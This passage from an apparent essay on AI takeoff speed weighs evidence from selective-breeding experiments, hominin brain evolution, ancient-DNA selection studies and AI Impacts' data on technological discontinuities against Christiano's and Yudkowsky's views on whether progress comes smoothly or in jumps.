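Other attempts to breed for learning have had mixed results. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that four separate lines of *Nasonia* wasps improved significantly within ten generations at associating a colour with a place to lay eggs. But Kawecki mentions a failed attempt to breed flies that would avoid an odour they had smelled while being shaken.

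Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025) reported a more revealing failure in *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*. They taught flies to associate one of two odours with sugar, then put them at the bottom of a Y-shaped maze with an odour in each arm. They bred only from flies that chose the arm with the sugar-associated odour both soon after training and four hours later. Selection changed the flies' climbing instead of their learning. The proportion of selected flies that chose correctly in the learning test was 0.522 in the fourth generation and 0.521 in the tenth.

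A fly had to climb out of the starting chamber before it could choose either odour, so the test selected for climbing as well as learning. Hamlin and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for about 61 per cent of the variation in climbing in the learning test, but only 7 per cent of the variation in correct choices. Under Lande's equation, a trait with so little genetic variation barely responds to selection. Breeding for an ability therefore requires a test that isolates it and a population that varies genetically in it.

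The best-known experiment of this kind raised similar doubts. The psychologist Robert Tryon ran rats through a maze with 17 blind alleys and counted how often they entered one. He bred one line from the rats that made the fewest errors and another from those that made the most. He reported in *Genetic differences in maze-learning ability in rats* (1940) that the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines hardly overlapped by the seventh generation. Further selection widened the gap very little.

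Searle (1949), in *The organization of hereditary maze-brightness and maze-dullness*, tested descendants of both lines on a range of other tasks. The dull rats matched or beat the bright ones on some of them. Searle attributed much of the difference between the lines to motivation and temperament. For example, the bright rats were keener on food, and the dull ones were more nervous of the apparatus. Tryon had bred rats that did well in his maze, but "bright" was a poor description of the traits he had selected.

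### Guppies with larger brains

An advantage of selecting for brain size is that researchers can measure it by weighing the brain. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brains that were large or small for their body length. Weighing a brain means killing the fish, so each pair had to breed first. According to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, the researchers began with 75 pairs in each of three populations, kept the offspring of the top and bottom quarters, and in later generations bred from the 30 pairs at each extreme.

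The large-brained and small-brained lines differed in brain size by 9 per cent after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a 13.6 per cent difference in the fourth generation. For the fifth, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* reports differences of 15.4 per cent in brain size and 11.9 per cent in the number of neurons, though another estimate of the brain size difference in that generation is only 12.5 per cent. Brain size responded rapidly to selection, but the response seems to have slowed after the first two generations.

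Large-brained females were better at learning whether a card with two symbols or one with four marked the side of the tank with food. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether this showed better cognition, since the fish might have differed in appetite, eyesight or an existing preference for one of the cards. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that all the fish ate every day, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in preference. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*, later found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But brain size didn't predict how females learned when researchers repeatedly swapped which choice earned the reward. So larger brains seem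 to help guppies with some tasks, but it would be premature to call large-brained guppies generally cleverer.

The large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Kotrschal (2015) also found that large-brained females grew more slowly for the first ten weeks after birth. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello helped propose the theory that brains grow at the expense of the gut. She told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and would like to see similar work on mammals.

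Even so, the guppies responded quickly. If each line accounts for half the difference, brains in the large-brained line grew by roughly 1.5 per cent a generation. The human brain tripled over some three million years, or about 120,000 generations of 25 years, which averages less than a thousandth of 1 per cent a generation. Guppies couldn't keep up their pace for long without new mutations. But if early hominids had similar genetic variation in brain size, a lack of variation probably didn't delay the first increases. The balance of drawbacks and benefits is a more plausible reason for any delay, as it is for the flies.

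### Traits that nobody was selecting

Selection on one trait also changes others, sometimes by a lot. The flies that Mery and Kawecki bred to avoid bitter fruit also got better at avoiding an odour they had met while being shaken, which involved a different kind of punishment and a different behaviour. Kawecki adds that they remembered this association better a day later, although the selection procedure had required them to remember for only a few hours. He takes this as evidence that selection improved a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences. On a tiny scale, this resembles Yudkowsky's point that selection for flint tools and social life produced a mind that could learn physics.

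In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farm foxes in Siberia for tameness towards people. Hare, Plyusnina and colleagues tested cubs after 45 years of this selection (*Social cognitive evolution in captive foxes is a correlated response to experimental domestication*, 2005). The cubs were as good as puppies at using human gestures, such as pointing, to find hidden food, and better than cubs from a control population. Nobody had previously bred or tested either population for this skill, which chimpanzees find harder than dogs do.

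Hare and colleagues think the skill was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. The foxes may not have needed any new mental abilities, because an animal that isn't afraid of people can use whatever social ability it already has with them. Yudkowsky raised a similar possibility in 2008, that a change in motivation let hominids use the same brainpower in new ways.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2020) traces Belyaev's animals to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had already been breeding foxes for decades. The experiment therefore did not turn wild foxes into dog-like ones in 45 years. The paper also concludes that other researchers have overstated how many typical features of domestic animals appeared because of selection for tameness alone, but the difference between the tame and control cubs doesn't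 depend on the overstated claim.

None of these experiments shows an unselected trait changing suddenly. Hare and colleagues tested the foxes after selection, so the skill could have risen gradually or appeared within a few generations. The evidence on lifespan and larval survival in flies and on gut size in guppies has the same weakness, because it comes from comparing selected lines with others after the change. Researchers would have to measure the unselected trait in every generation to find a sudden change.

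The closest example of what happens when selection shifts comes from maize. After 48 generations of selecting for low oil or low protein, the Illinois breeders began selecting some of those plants for high values instead. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that the response was rapid. The decline reversed because the breeders changed what they selected for, and no threshold in the biology of maize was involved. The selection-shift explanation requires that something similar happened to our ancestors, on a much larger scale.

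### How far this is from breeding monkeys

The animal experiments ran for between five and about fifty generations. For chimpanzees, at 25 years a generation, that would take 125 to 1,250 years, and even the 100 generations of the maize record would take 2,500. When asking about chimpanzees and culture, Ngo allowed for perhaps 100,000 years of selection. Over a few dozen generations, selection mostly reshuffles variation already in the population, and the resulting changes tend to be smooth. The experiments therefore wouldn't reveal a threshold that lies beyond that variation.

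The tests were also narrow, and each measured what an animal could do by itself. None of these experiments selected for cumulative culture, or even for learning from others of the species. The thresholds in Boyd and Richerson's models and in Lewis and Laland's simulation both depend on animals learning from each other, so these experiments could not have revealed either. Breeders could probably improve copying in monkeys for many generations by scoring each animal on how well it imitates a demonstrator, and that score might rise as smoothly as the oil content of maize did. Shah and Ngo disagree about whether the monkeys would progress towards a civilisation as smoothly as their scores rose.

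## Fossils, genomes and ape comparisons: did the target of selection change?

The selection-shift explanation holds that human capability rose abruptly because selection began to favour it. If so, selection on cognitive or cultural ability should have strengthened before or during that rise. Fitness remained the target throughout, so the question is whether the pressure on these abilities changed.

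The threshold explanation doesn't need a change in the target of selection, but it doesn't exclude one. Once an ape had crossed a threshold, a little more cleverness might have brought more offspring than before, which would have strengthened selection for cleverness. So evidence of constant selection would weaken Christiano's argument more than evidence of rising selection can support it.

Researchers can't observe selection acting on extinct animals, so they have measured fossil skulls, tracked gene variants in DNA from ancient skeletons, and compared living apes with small children.

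### The growth of hominin brains

Specialists have long disagreed about whether hominin brains grew steadily or in bursts. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, drew on fourteen earlier studies and found two phases of growth. Brain size changed little from about 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago.

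*Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* (2013) describes a gradual increase in brain size with large steps about 1.9 million and 100,000 years ago. The earlier step, an 80 per cent increase with the appearance of *Homo erectus*, happened when at least five of the seven main lake basins in the East African Rift were active. The changing landscape could have altered what selection favoured. However, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, warn that such correlations are weak evidence about causes. For example, brains may have grown for some other reason and then allowed their owners to live in variable environments.

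Part of the disagreement comes from mixing two kinds of change. Brains could have grown within each species, or later species could have had larger brains than earlier ones even if no species changed during its existence. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) separated the two statistically in a sample of 285 skulls, allowing for body size and relatedness between species. Within species, later individuals had larger brains for their body size. The study found no further trend from earlier species to later ones, and the number of times a lineage had split did not predict brain size.

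Brain size also grew faster in later species. Growth was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. The correlation between a species' recency and its rate of brain growth was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues conclude that selection for larger brains varied in strength between species and periods, and reject the older idea of one weak, constant pressure throughout human evolution. They add that the acceleration fits a feedback between brain size and factors such as culture, technology or language. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019), Miller, Barton and Nunn had already found accelerating growth when they compared whole species.

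This is probably the best fossil evidence for a shift in selection, but it has two weaknesses. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body mass estimate of their own, so Püschel and colleagues filled the gaps with random values from the range known for each species. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different values and different family trees, and the main result held. The other weakness is that growth can speed up without a change in selection. By Lande's equation, this happens if the trait's genetic variance increases, and skulls don't reveal genetic variance.

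Tattersall, by contrast, finds that brain size often went long periods without growing, both within regions and across the Old World. He argues that social competition, or any other process within species, would have produced smoother growth. If he and Gingerich are right about the pauses, changes in selection could still explain the growth, but the pressure would have had to strengthen about two million years ago, weaken, and strengthen again more than a million years later.

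Gingerich's figures also bear on Christiano's claim that selection neglected easy improvements. He estimates that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, almost exactly the rate that biologists find in field studies today. The first phase of growth lasted 500,000 years, or 20,000 generations of 25 years. If every change had been an increase, brains would have grown by an absurd 3,000 standard deviations, so nearly all the changes must have cancelled out. Some of them would have been due to chance. But brains evidently could change quickly, though for most of the time they did not change in a consistent direction.

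*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) reports that hominin brain size at first closely followed body size and grew more independently only over the last 500,000 years. Much of the early growth in brain size may therefore have come from selection for bigger bodies rather than for intelligence.

### Brains and technology out of step

Brain growth and technology did not rise together, as they should have if brain growth had driven technology directly. The first stone tools came at least 800,000 years before Gingerich's first phase of growth, and hominins kept making tools through a second pause in brain growth that lasted another 800,000 years. Farming began only at about the time the last phase of growth ended.

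The early part of this sequence fits the selection-shift explanation quite well. Once hominins depended on tools, those better at making them or learning to make them might have left more offspring, and larger brains would have followed. The dates are consistent with this order of events, but they don't establish that toolmaking caused brains to grow.

Small-brained hominins also survived until late in human evolution. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. It stood about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, yet it made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres and lived at the same time as the Neanderthals. A brain-size threshold alone can't explain which hominins made tools, and selection evidently didn't favour large brains in all of them.

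In the 1980s and 1990s, when genetics had begun to settle old questions about human origins, some researchers wondered whether a single mutation had triggered the faster pace of change that archaeologists see after about 50,000 years ago. That would be the clearest example of a threshold. The record offers little support for it, because toolmaking, two phases of brain growth and farming all began at widely separated times. A mutation that made everyone modern would also have had to spread through the whole species, and geneticists have found that new mutations rarely spread this way during human evolution. One such mutation could still have done so, but researchers haven't needed to assume one to explain the dates.

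### A model without direct selection for larger brains

Even if brains grew faster and faster, selection may not have favoured large brains as such. The biologist Mauricio González-Forero has explored this possibility in a mathematical model. In the model, genes control how much energy a female spends at each age on growing her brain, her ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs) and the rest of her body. Her brain allows her to learn and remember skills, which bring in more energy. The number of follicles close to releasing an egg determines her fertility.

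In 2018, González-Forero and Andy Gardner used an early version of the model to test which kinds of problems would lead to human-sized brains. A female could face nature alone, cooperate with a partner, compete with another individual, or join a partner against another pair. The results came closest to *Homo sapiens* when 60 per cent of the challenges were solitary, 30 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent contests between groups. Cooperation led to smaller brains, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills instead of growing a brain that needed more energy. Conflict could start an arms race in brain size, but the energy that large brains needed kept them from settling at a human size.

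In the model, human-sized brains also required weakly diminishing returns to learning, meaning that skilled people still gain a good deal by learning more. Culture might provide this, since a skilled adult in a knowledgeable group always has more to learn, but the model doesn't simulate culture, so it can't show that culture did.

The 2018 version of the model calculated only where evolution would end. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) calculates the path there. It begins with females with brains and bodies about the size of an australopith's, then makes most of their challenges solitary and weakens the diminishing returns to learning. Over the following generations, the average adult brain mass rises from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

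Selection in this model acts directly only on the number of follicles. Leaving out a factor for mutation, the change in brain size is

change in brain size = sum over all ages of (covariance of brain size with follicle number at that age × direct selection on follicle number at that age)

If the covariances were zero, brain size would not evolve. Brain size increases over generations because genes that direct more energy to the brain early in life also lead to more follicles later. In the terms of breeding experiments, this increase is a correlated response to selection on fertility. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore describe human brain size as a possible by-product.

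This result contradicts the selection-shift explanation only if "favour" refers to direct selection, which is the effect of a trait on fitness when all other traits stay the same. In the model, a female with a larger brain and no more follicles has no extra offspring, because survival is constant and fertility depends on follicles alone. Over her life, though, the larger brain helps her gain skills, which bring her energy to grow more follicles. González-Forero also calculates total selection, which includes these later effects, and finds that it favoured larger brains at every age at the start of the human scenario. He objects that total selection does not separate what selection does from what development allows.

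The total effect seems more relevant to an argument about AI. Christiano claims that better brains did little to increase an ape's number of descendants until circumstances changed, and his claim doesn't depend on how they later increased it. The model is consistent with this, since brain size settles at a low level under australopith conditions, and genes for growing a larger brain spread after conditions change. But González-Forero introduces the change himself, so the model illustrates what a shift in conditions could do but doesn't explain why one happened.

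The result also depended on the starting point, since a different ancestral genotype under the same human conditions led to a population with no brains. To reach human size, the females had to begin with genes that let them grow large bodies. This somewhat supports Ngo's suspicion that a valuable ability may require others first, in which case even a search aimed directly at that ability could make little progress for a long time and then advance quickly.

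The model's simulated adults match the fossils partly because González-Forero chose the proportions of the different challenges that best reproduced each species' brain and body size. The model has 26 parameters, 12 of them estimated from data. The simulated path to *Homo sapiens* looks fairly realistic, but simulated *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its final brain size much too early, and the brain of simulated *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and nearly 1,000 grams, probably because conditions change so suddenly. González-Forero says he has shown why human brain size could have evolved, not why it did. An earlier study concluded that direct selection for brain size must have driven the growth, but it assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant.

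### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Selection might have changed human minds during the rise of technology in ways that skulls don't reveal. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in ancient DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Migration also changes how common a gene variant is, so they tested whether when people lived predicted their variants better than their relatedness to the rest of the sample did.

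They applied the same test to polygenic scores. To build one, researchers find genetic variants that are slightly more common in living people who have more of some trait. A person's score is the number of these variants they carry, each weighted by how strongly it is linked to the trait. The table shows the estimated change in average scores over ten thousand years, in standard deviations.

| Trait in living people | Change in average score |
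|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 ± 0.13 |

Weak selection could have produced these changes. Akbari and colleagues assume 29 years to a generation, so ten thousand years is about 345 generations, and the score for intelligence tests rose by about 0.002 standard deviations per generation. If selection had acted steadily on the score itself, Lande's equation implies that somebody one standard deviation above average left about 0.2 per cent more offspring.

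The timing fits poorly with the idea that selection caused the technological jump. Most of the increase in the three genetic scores for test results, income and schooling happened before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then has been close to zero. In twentieth-century Iceland, selection favoured variants associated with less schooling. Technology grew fastest while selection on these variants had stopped or reversed. Cumulative culture, which can improve within a single lifetime, is a much better explanation for that growth.

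The results also don't show when the pressure began. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* (2022) reports that genetic scores for cognitive traits stagnated or declined slightly between the Early Upper Palaeolithic, more than 30,000 years ago, and the arrival of farming. If this is right, farming may have strengthened selection rather than resulted from it. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* examined 3,244 ancient West Eurasians and also found that a score for general cognition had risen. But the part of the score that relates to language, in stretches of DNA that changed unusually quickly in our ancestors, stayed flat for almost 19,000 years. Any selection for language in those stretches seems to have happened earlier.

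### What a polygenic score measures

A genetic score for intelligence-test performance does not measure how intelligent ancient people were, because researchers choose and weight its variants by studying people who went to modern schools and took modern tests. A variant that helps a child sit still in a classroom could raise the score but might have had a quite different effect on a Bronze Age herder. Akbari and colleagues stress that test results, household income and years of schooling could not have been measured in the preliterate societies where most of this selection happened.

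The researchers tried to identify what selection was favouring but could not. Genetic variants associated with more schooling fall into two groups, one linked to cognitive performance and one to other qualities, and the evidence of selection was about equally strong in both. A genetic score for brain volume, which is genetically correlated with schooling, showed no sign of selection. The variants that raise the schooling, income and intelligence scores also overlap heavily with those that lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection might have been acting on metabolism and raising the scores through that overlap.

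Comparisons between populations are even riskier. Nearby variants tend to be inherited together, and a score often relies on a variant that is only near the one with the effect. Which variants are inherited together differs between populations, so a score that works in one can be misleading in another. Ancestry can also create trends that selection did not cause. When Akbari and colleagues looked at height without correcting for ancestry, they found a highly significant trend, which disappeared after the correction.

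Parents' genes also affect the home a child grows up in, so a variant can be associated with more schooling without having any biological effect in the child. Studies that compare family members can separate the two effects, but their samples are smaller. Using scores from such studies, Akbari and colleagues again found a rise in the variants that act through the child, though the evidence was much weaker. They also found the rise using weights from East Asian studies, and an error in correcting for European ancestry is unlikely to have produced that result. So something in this group of variants probably was under selection.

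Other researchers are less sure. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, a 2023 review that predates these results, found conflicting data on selection for income and education, and little information from Africa or Asia. The missing information matters because people took up farming and built cities independently in several parts of the world, and a change in selection that researchers have found only in West Eurasia can't explain why this also happened in China and Mexico.

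### Apes and two-year-olds

Another approach is to ask which abilities separate humans from apes. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees, orang-utans and children aged two and a half the same set of tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises the results. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, on physical tasks such as remembering where food was. They did far better than either ape on social tasks such as copying a solution they had just seen. Later tests of bonobos gave similar results.

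Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the tests didn't support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. They proposed instead that humans have special social skills that let children acquire their group's knowledge, which is one version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Muthukrishna and colleagues note that Andrew Whiten and Carel van Schaik had first used the name for a different claim, that culture drove the evolution of large brains in other great apes.

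The result fits Christiano's suggestion that chimpanzees lack particular skills that selection had neglected. A child of two and a half has a much larger brain than an adult chimpanzee, but the children had no clear advantage on the physical tests. They did better at learning from and communicating with others, skills that Christiano thinks simple changes could have greatly improved in apes. The result also fits the threshold explanation, because in models of cultural transmission a modest gain in copying can have very large effects.

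There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this comparison. The experimenters were human, so the children, unlike the apes, were dealing with their own species. The children had also spent more than two years around people who talked to them and showed them things, which may account for some of their social skill. The paper on ravens reports that they do about as well as great apes on tests of this kind, although their brains are far smaller. If the tests can't distinguish a raven from an ape, children and chimpanzees may get similar scores even if they reason about the physical world differently.

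Supporters of the other version of the hypothesis also doubt that social and general skills evolve separately. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) reason in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* that selection for learning from others should also improve learning alone. They compared Sumatran orang-utans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both lived under similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The Sumatrans also explored more cautiously and less roughly, which may partly explain their better performance, much as temperament helped Tryon's maze-bright rats. Because the study compared only two species, any other difference in their histories could also explain the result.

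According to the rival Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, brains grew because cleverer individuals could outmanoeuvre their companions. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) treats this and the cultural hypothesis as the two main accounts in which runaway evolution can occur, either because each gain in cunning raises the standard that rivals have to meet or because each gain in learning leaves more knowledge for the next generation to learn. Both would make selection on brains strengthen over time, so the acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found is consistent with both. They have different implications for Christiano's argument, because selection came to favour something close to technological ability under the cultural hypothesis, while technology was a by-product throughout under the Machiavellian one.

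### Why growth doesn't reveal its cause

Lande's equation shows why fossils leave open which trait selection was acting on. Suppose brain size has a genetic variance of 1 and grows by one unit over some period. Direct selection on brain size with a strength of 1 would produce this growth, but so would selection with a strength of 2 on another trait whose covariance with brain size is 0.5, with no direct selection on brain size. The skulls would be the same in both cases. Biologists can sometimes separate such cases in living animals by recording which individuals have the most offspring, but no such record exists for hominins.

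Technological ability is a harder case, because nobody has measured past selection on it and it may never have been a single trait. A hominin who was good at making tools probably also had steady hands, patience, a good memory and companions worth copying, and selection could have favoured any of these for reasons unrelated to tools. As Christiano says, selection on apes was very plausibly not mainly for technology, since apes use so little of it. We do not know from fossils or genomes how far that changed in the human line, or whether technological ability would have risen smoothly if selection had favoured it all along.

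## The history of technology: does deliberate optimisation make progress smooth?

Christiano's argument depends as much on engineering as on biology, because he expects steady improvement in measures that people work on and sudden jumps in those they neglect. We can't test this claim with fossils, but we can with engineering records, which track the speed, size and power of products, sometimes over many centuries.

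### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept extending until 2020, collects such records to find out how often technology progresses abruptly. The researchers compared each new record with the trend before it:

size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose something had been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old pace, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to lie well outside it.

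AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers searched for sudden jumps in technological progress. They gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on social media and offering a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then studied cases for which they could find data. Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 had a jump of more than ten years' progress and 15 had a large one. Only 12 had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of these. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, the shares would presumably be lower for technologies chosen at random.

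On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend. Most progress therefore came in smaller steps, even in trends chosen because they looked jumpy, which supports Christiano's view that steady progress is normal. But AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress, a threshold that suits technologies that improve slowly. In a field that moves as fast as AI, a jump worth two years of progress could matter a great deal.

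The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing along a curve that steepened towards a vertical line in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

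### Did people care about the measures that jumped?

The most direct test of Christiano's premise would compare measures people worked hard to improve with measures they neglected. AI Impacts did not make this comparison. Its researchers left out measures "very far from anyone's concern", such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because they expected such measures to jump for uninteresting reasons. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) lists as an open question whether jumps are rarer when people work harder and more directly on improving a measure.

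AI Impacts did make a related comparison between features, which are desirable but not the main point of a product or activity, and measures of performance, which come close to the main point. For example, a ship's size is a feature, while the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day is a measure of performance.

| Type of measure | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years |
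|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This is the pattern Christiano would expect. If large jumps were equally common in features and in product performance, there would be only about a 1.3 per cent chance that six trends drawn at random from the first 30 would all lack a large jump. However, the trends are not independent. Nine of the 15 with large jumps concern the height of structures, the size of ships or the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and a single pyramid or aeroplane could produce a jump in several of them. The way AI Impacts found its cases may also have exaggerated the difference, because people who suggest a famous jump tend to name the measure that jumped.

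Some cases fit the premise very well. In the First World War, Germany built the Paris Gun to shell the city from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, a 227-year jump in the greatest altitude anyone had reached. The Germans wanted to frighten Parisians and had no interest in altitude itself. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building. The *Great Eastern* was an enormous ship but a commercial failure, and its owners never filled its holds. Nuclear weapons brought a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

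Whether progress looks smooth can depend on the exact measure, as the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic shows. In 1858 it carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, while the fastest ships took more than a week. For a short message, that was a jump equal to about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

But people can work very hard on a feature. Passenger lines had competed for decades over how fast they could cross the Atlantic, and the fastest liner held a title, the Blue Riband. Yet four of the ten large, robust jumps were in the speed of sending people, messages or weapons across the Atlantic. AI Impacts must have classed at least two of these three measures of speed as features, because none of the product-performance trends had a large jump and only one of the "other" trends did.

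### When steady progress reaches a threshold

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a 351-year jump. But aeroplanes had become faster gradually. Between 1903 and 1976, airspeed records had only one jump of more than ten years, in 1956. The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners reached about six years later. If the Flyer could have crossed the Atlantic, it would barely have stood out on a graph of crossing speeds. Over the next 16 years aeroplanes gained speed and range, and all their extra speed appeared on the graph at once when they could finally fly the whole distance.

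Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must go very fast to reach another continent at all. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a speed of roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest aeroplane to have crossed by then flew at 288 knots. Anyone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted a jump in how fast weapons could cross the ocean.

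These cases count against Christiano's premise because people cared about how fast they could cross the Atlantic, and the speed still jumped. Steady work on aeroplanes could not make it rise gradually, since an aeroplane with half the necessary range can't carry passengers across. But people who followed the range of aeroplanes had years of warning, and aeroplanes were already useful for shorter trips.

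For AI, much depends on whether a system that can do most of a task is useful. In a footnote to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo suggests that it often will be, because people can do the parts of a job that the AI can't. An animal has no such help, so it has to be good at everything it needs to survive. Long-distance aeroplanes were similar, because they had to cover the whole distance themselves.

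### Yudkowsky's examples

Christiano asked for historical examples of a technology that suddenly worked once somebody found a missing ingredient. He and Yudkowsky discussed several in 2021, and the first nuclear pile is the clearest.

A pile is a stack of material in which atoms split and release neutrons, which can split further atoms. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If *k* is below 1, a single neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), the same formula as for the length of a chain of copied skills. At *k* = 0.999, the total is 1,000 neutrons. At *k* = 1.001, the number doubles about every 700 generations and keeps growing until something stops it. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago raised *k* gradually by adding to the pile. Yudkowsky notes that an almost critical pile existed only about an hour before the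 critical one. The physicists' progress in *k* was smooth, but the strength of the reaction, which was their goal, changed abruptly. They also had extraordinary resources, since the pile was part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

The Wright Flyer had no such backing. Yudkowsky contrasts the work of two brothers, who concentrated on stability and built a wind tunnel, with everything the world was then spending on better ways to travel. The distance a powered aeroplane could fly jumped from nothing to hundreds of feet. But the Flyer was of little use as transport, and aeroplanes took another 16 years to beat ships across the Atlantic. So although the Flyer's success was sudden, it is a poor example of a machine suddenly changing the world.

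Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, broke the trend in playing strength even though it contained little new technology. He says DeepMind's team had about 15 people and access to Google's specialised chips, while the other groups working on Go were small. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers, and that this one was still only a few years' worth of progress. He would expect playing strength to rise smoothly with spending on research, but admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail.

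Go was not among the 38 trends. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, by Nuño Sempere, quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts calls Go a particularly important case to check, adjusting for the computing power used. Without that adjustment, a graph of playing strength could show a jump that came mostly from more hardware.

AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky says its accuracy shocked specialists who had already been surprised by the first AlphaFold, and that only the second version was good enough to start replacing other methods of finding them. He credits DeepMind's rare ability to combine many existing techniques in one system. Christiano did not know how many people had been working on the problem, and guessed that the result was worth fairly little. He said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far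 more than it cost, but a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it worked. Neither man gave figures for accuracy, spending or value, so the exchange doesn't show whose view AlphaFold 2 supports.

Yudkowsky's last example is Bitcoin, which a single author or small group published under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. He says that no earlier digital currency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that any measure jumped. Bitcoin began with almost no transactions, so it had to pass through a tenth of its later volume on the way up. The lack of a weaker predecessor meant that people had little warning before Bitcoin appeared, but it doesn't show that Bitcoin had a large effect right away. Christiano replied that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI industry of 2021.

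### How crowded is the field?

Christiano thinks jumps become rarer as more people work on a technology. He accepts that individual projects often start working suddenly, for instance when somebody learns a trick that others already use. He doesn't expect such jumps from the leading projects, because they have already made the easy improvements.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why crowding could matter. Suppose a technology improves by one step each time total spending on it doubles. If the world has spent $10 million so far and a large company adds $100 million, the total grows elevenfold and the technology improves by about three and a half steps at once. If the world has already spent $1 trillion, the same $100 million improves it by less than a thousandth of a step.

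The calculation assumes that all the earlier money went into the approach that turns out to matter. Yudkowsky doubts this. He points out that companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but hardly any of that money went into programs of that kind. AlphaGo came from a crowded field if the field is software, but not if it is Go programs. Similarly, heavier-than-air flight was a small field in 1903, but transport was a huge one. If someone can decide afterwards which field counts, they can explain almost any jump by a lack of competition, and the claim that crowded fields progress smoothly becomes very hard to disprove.

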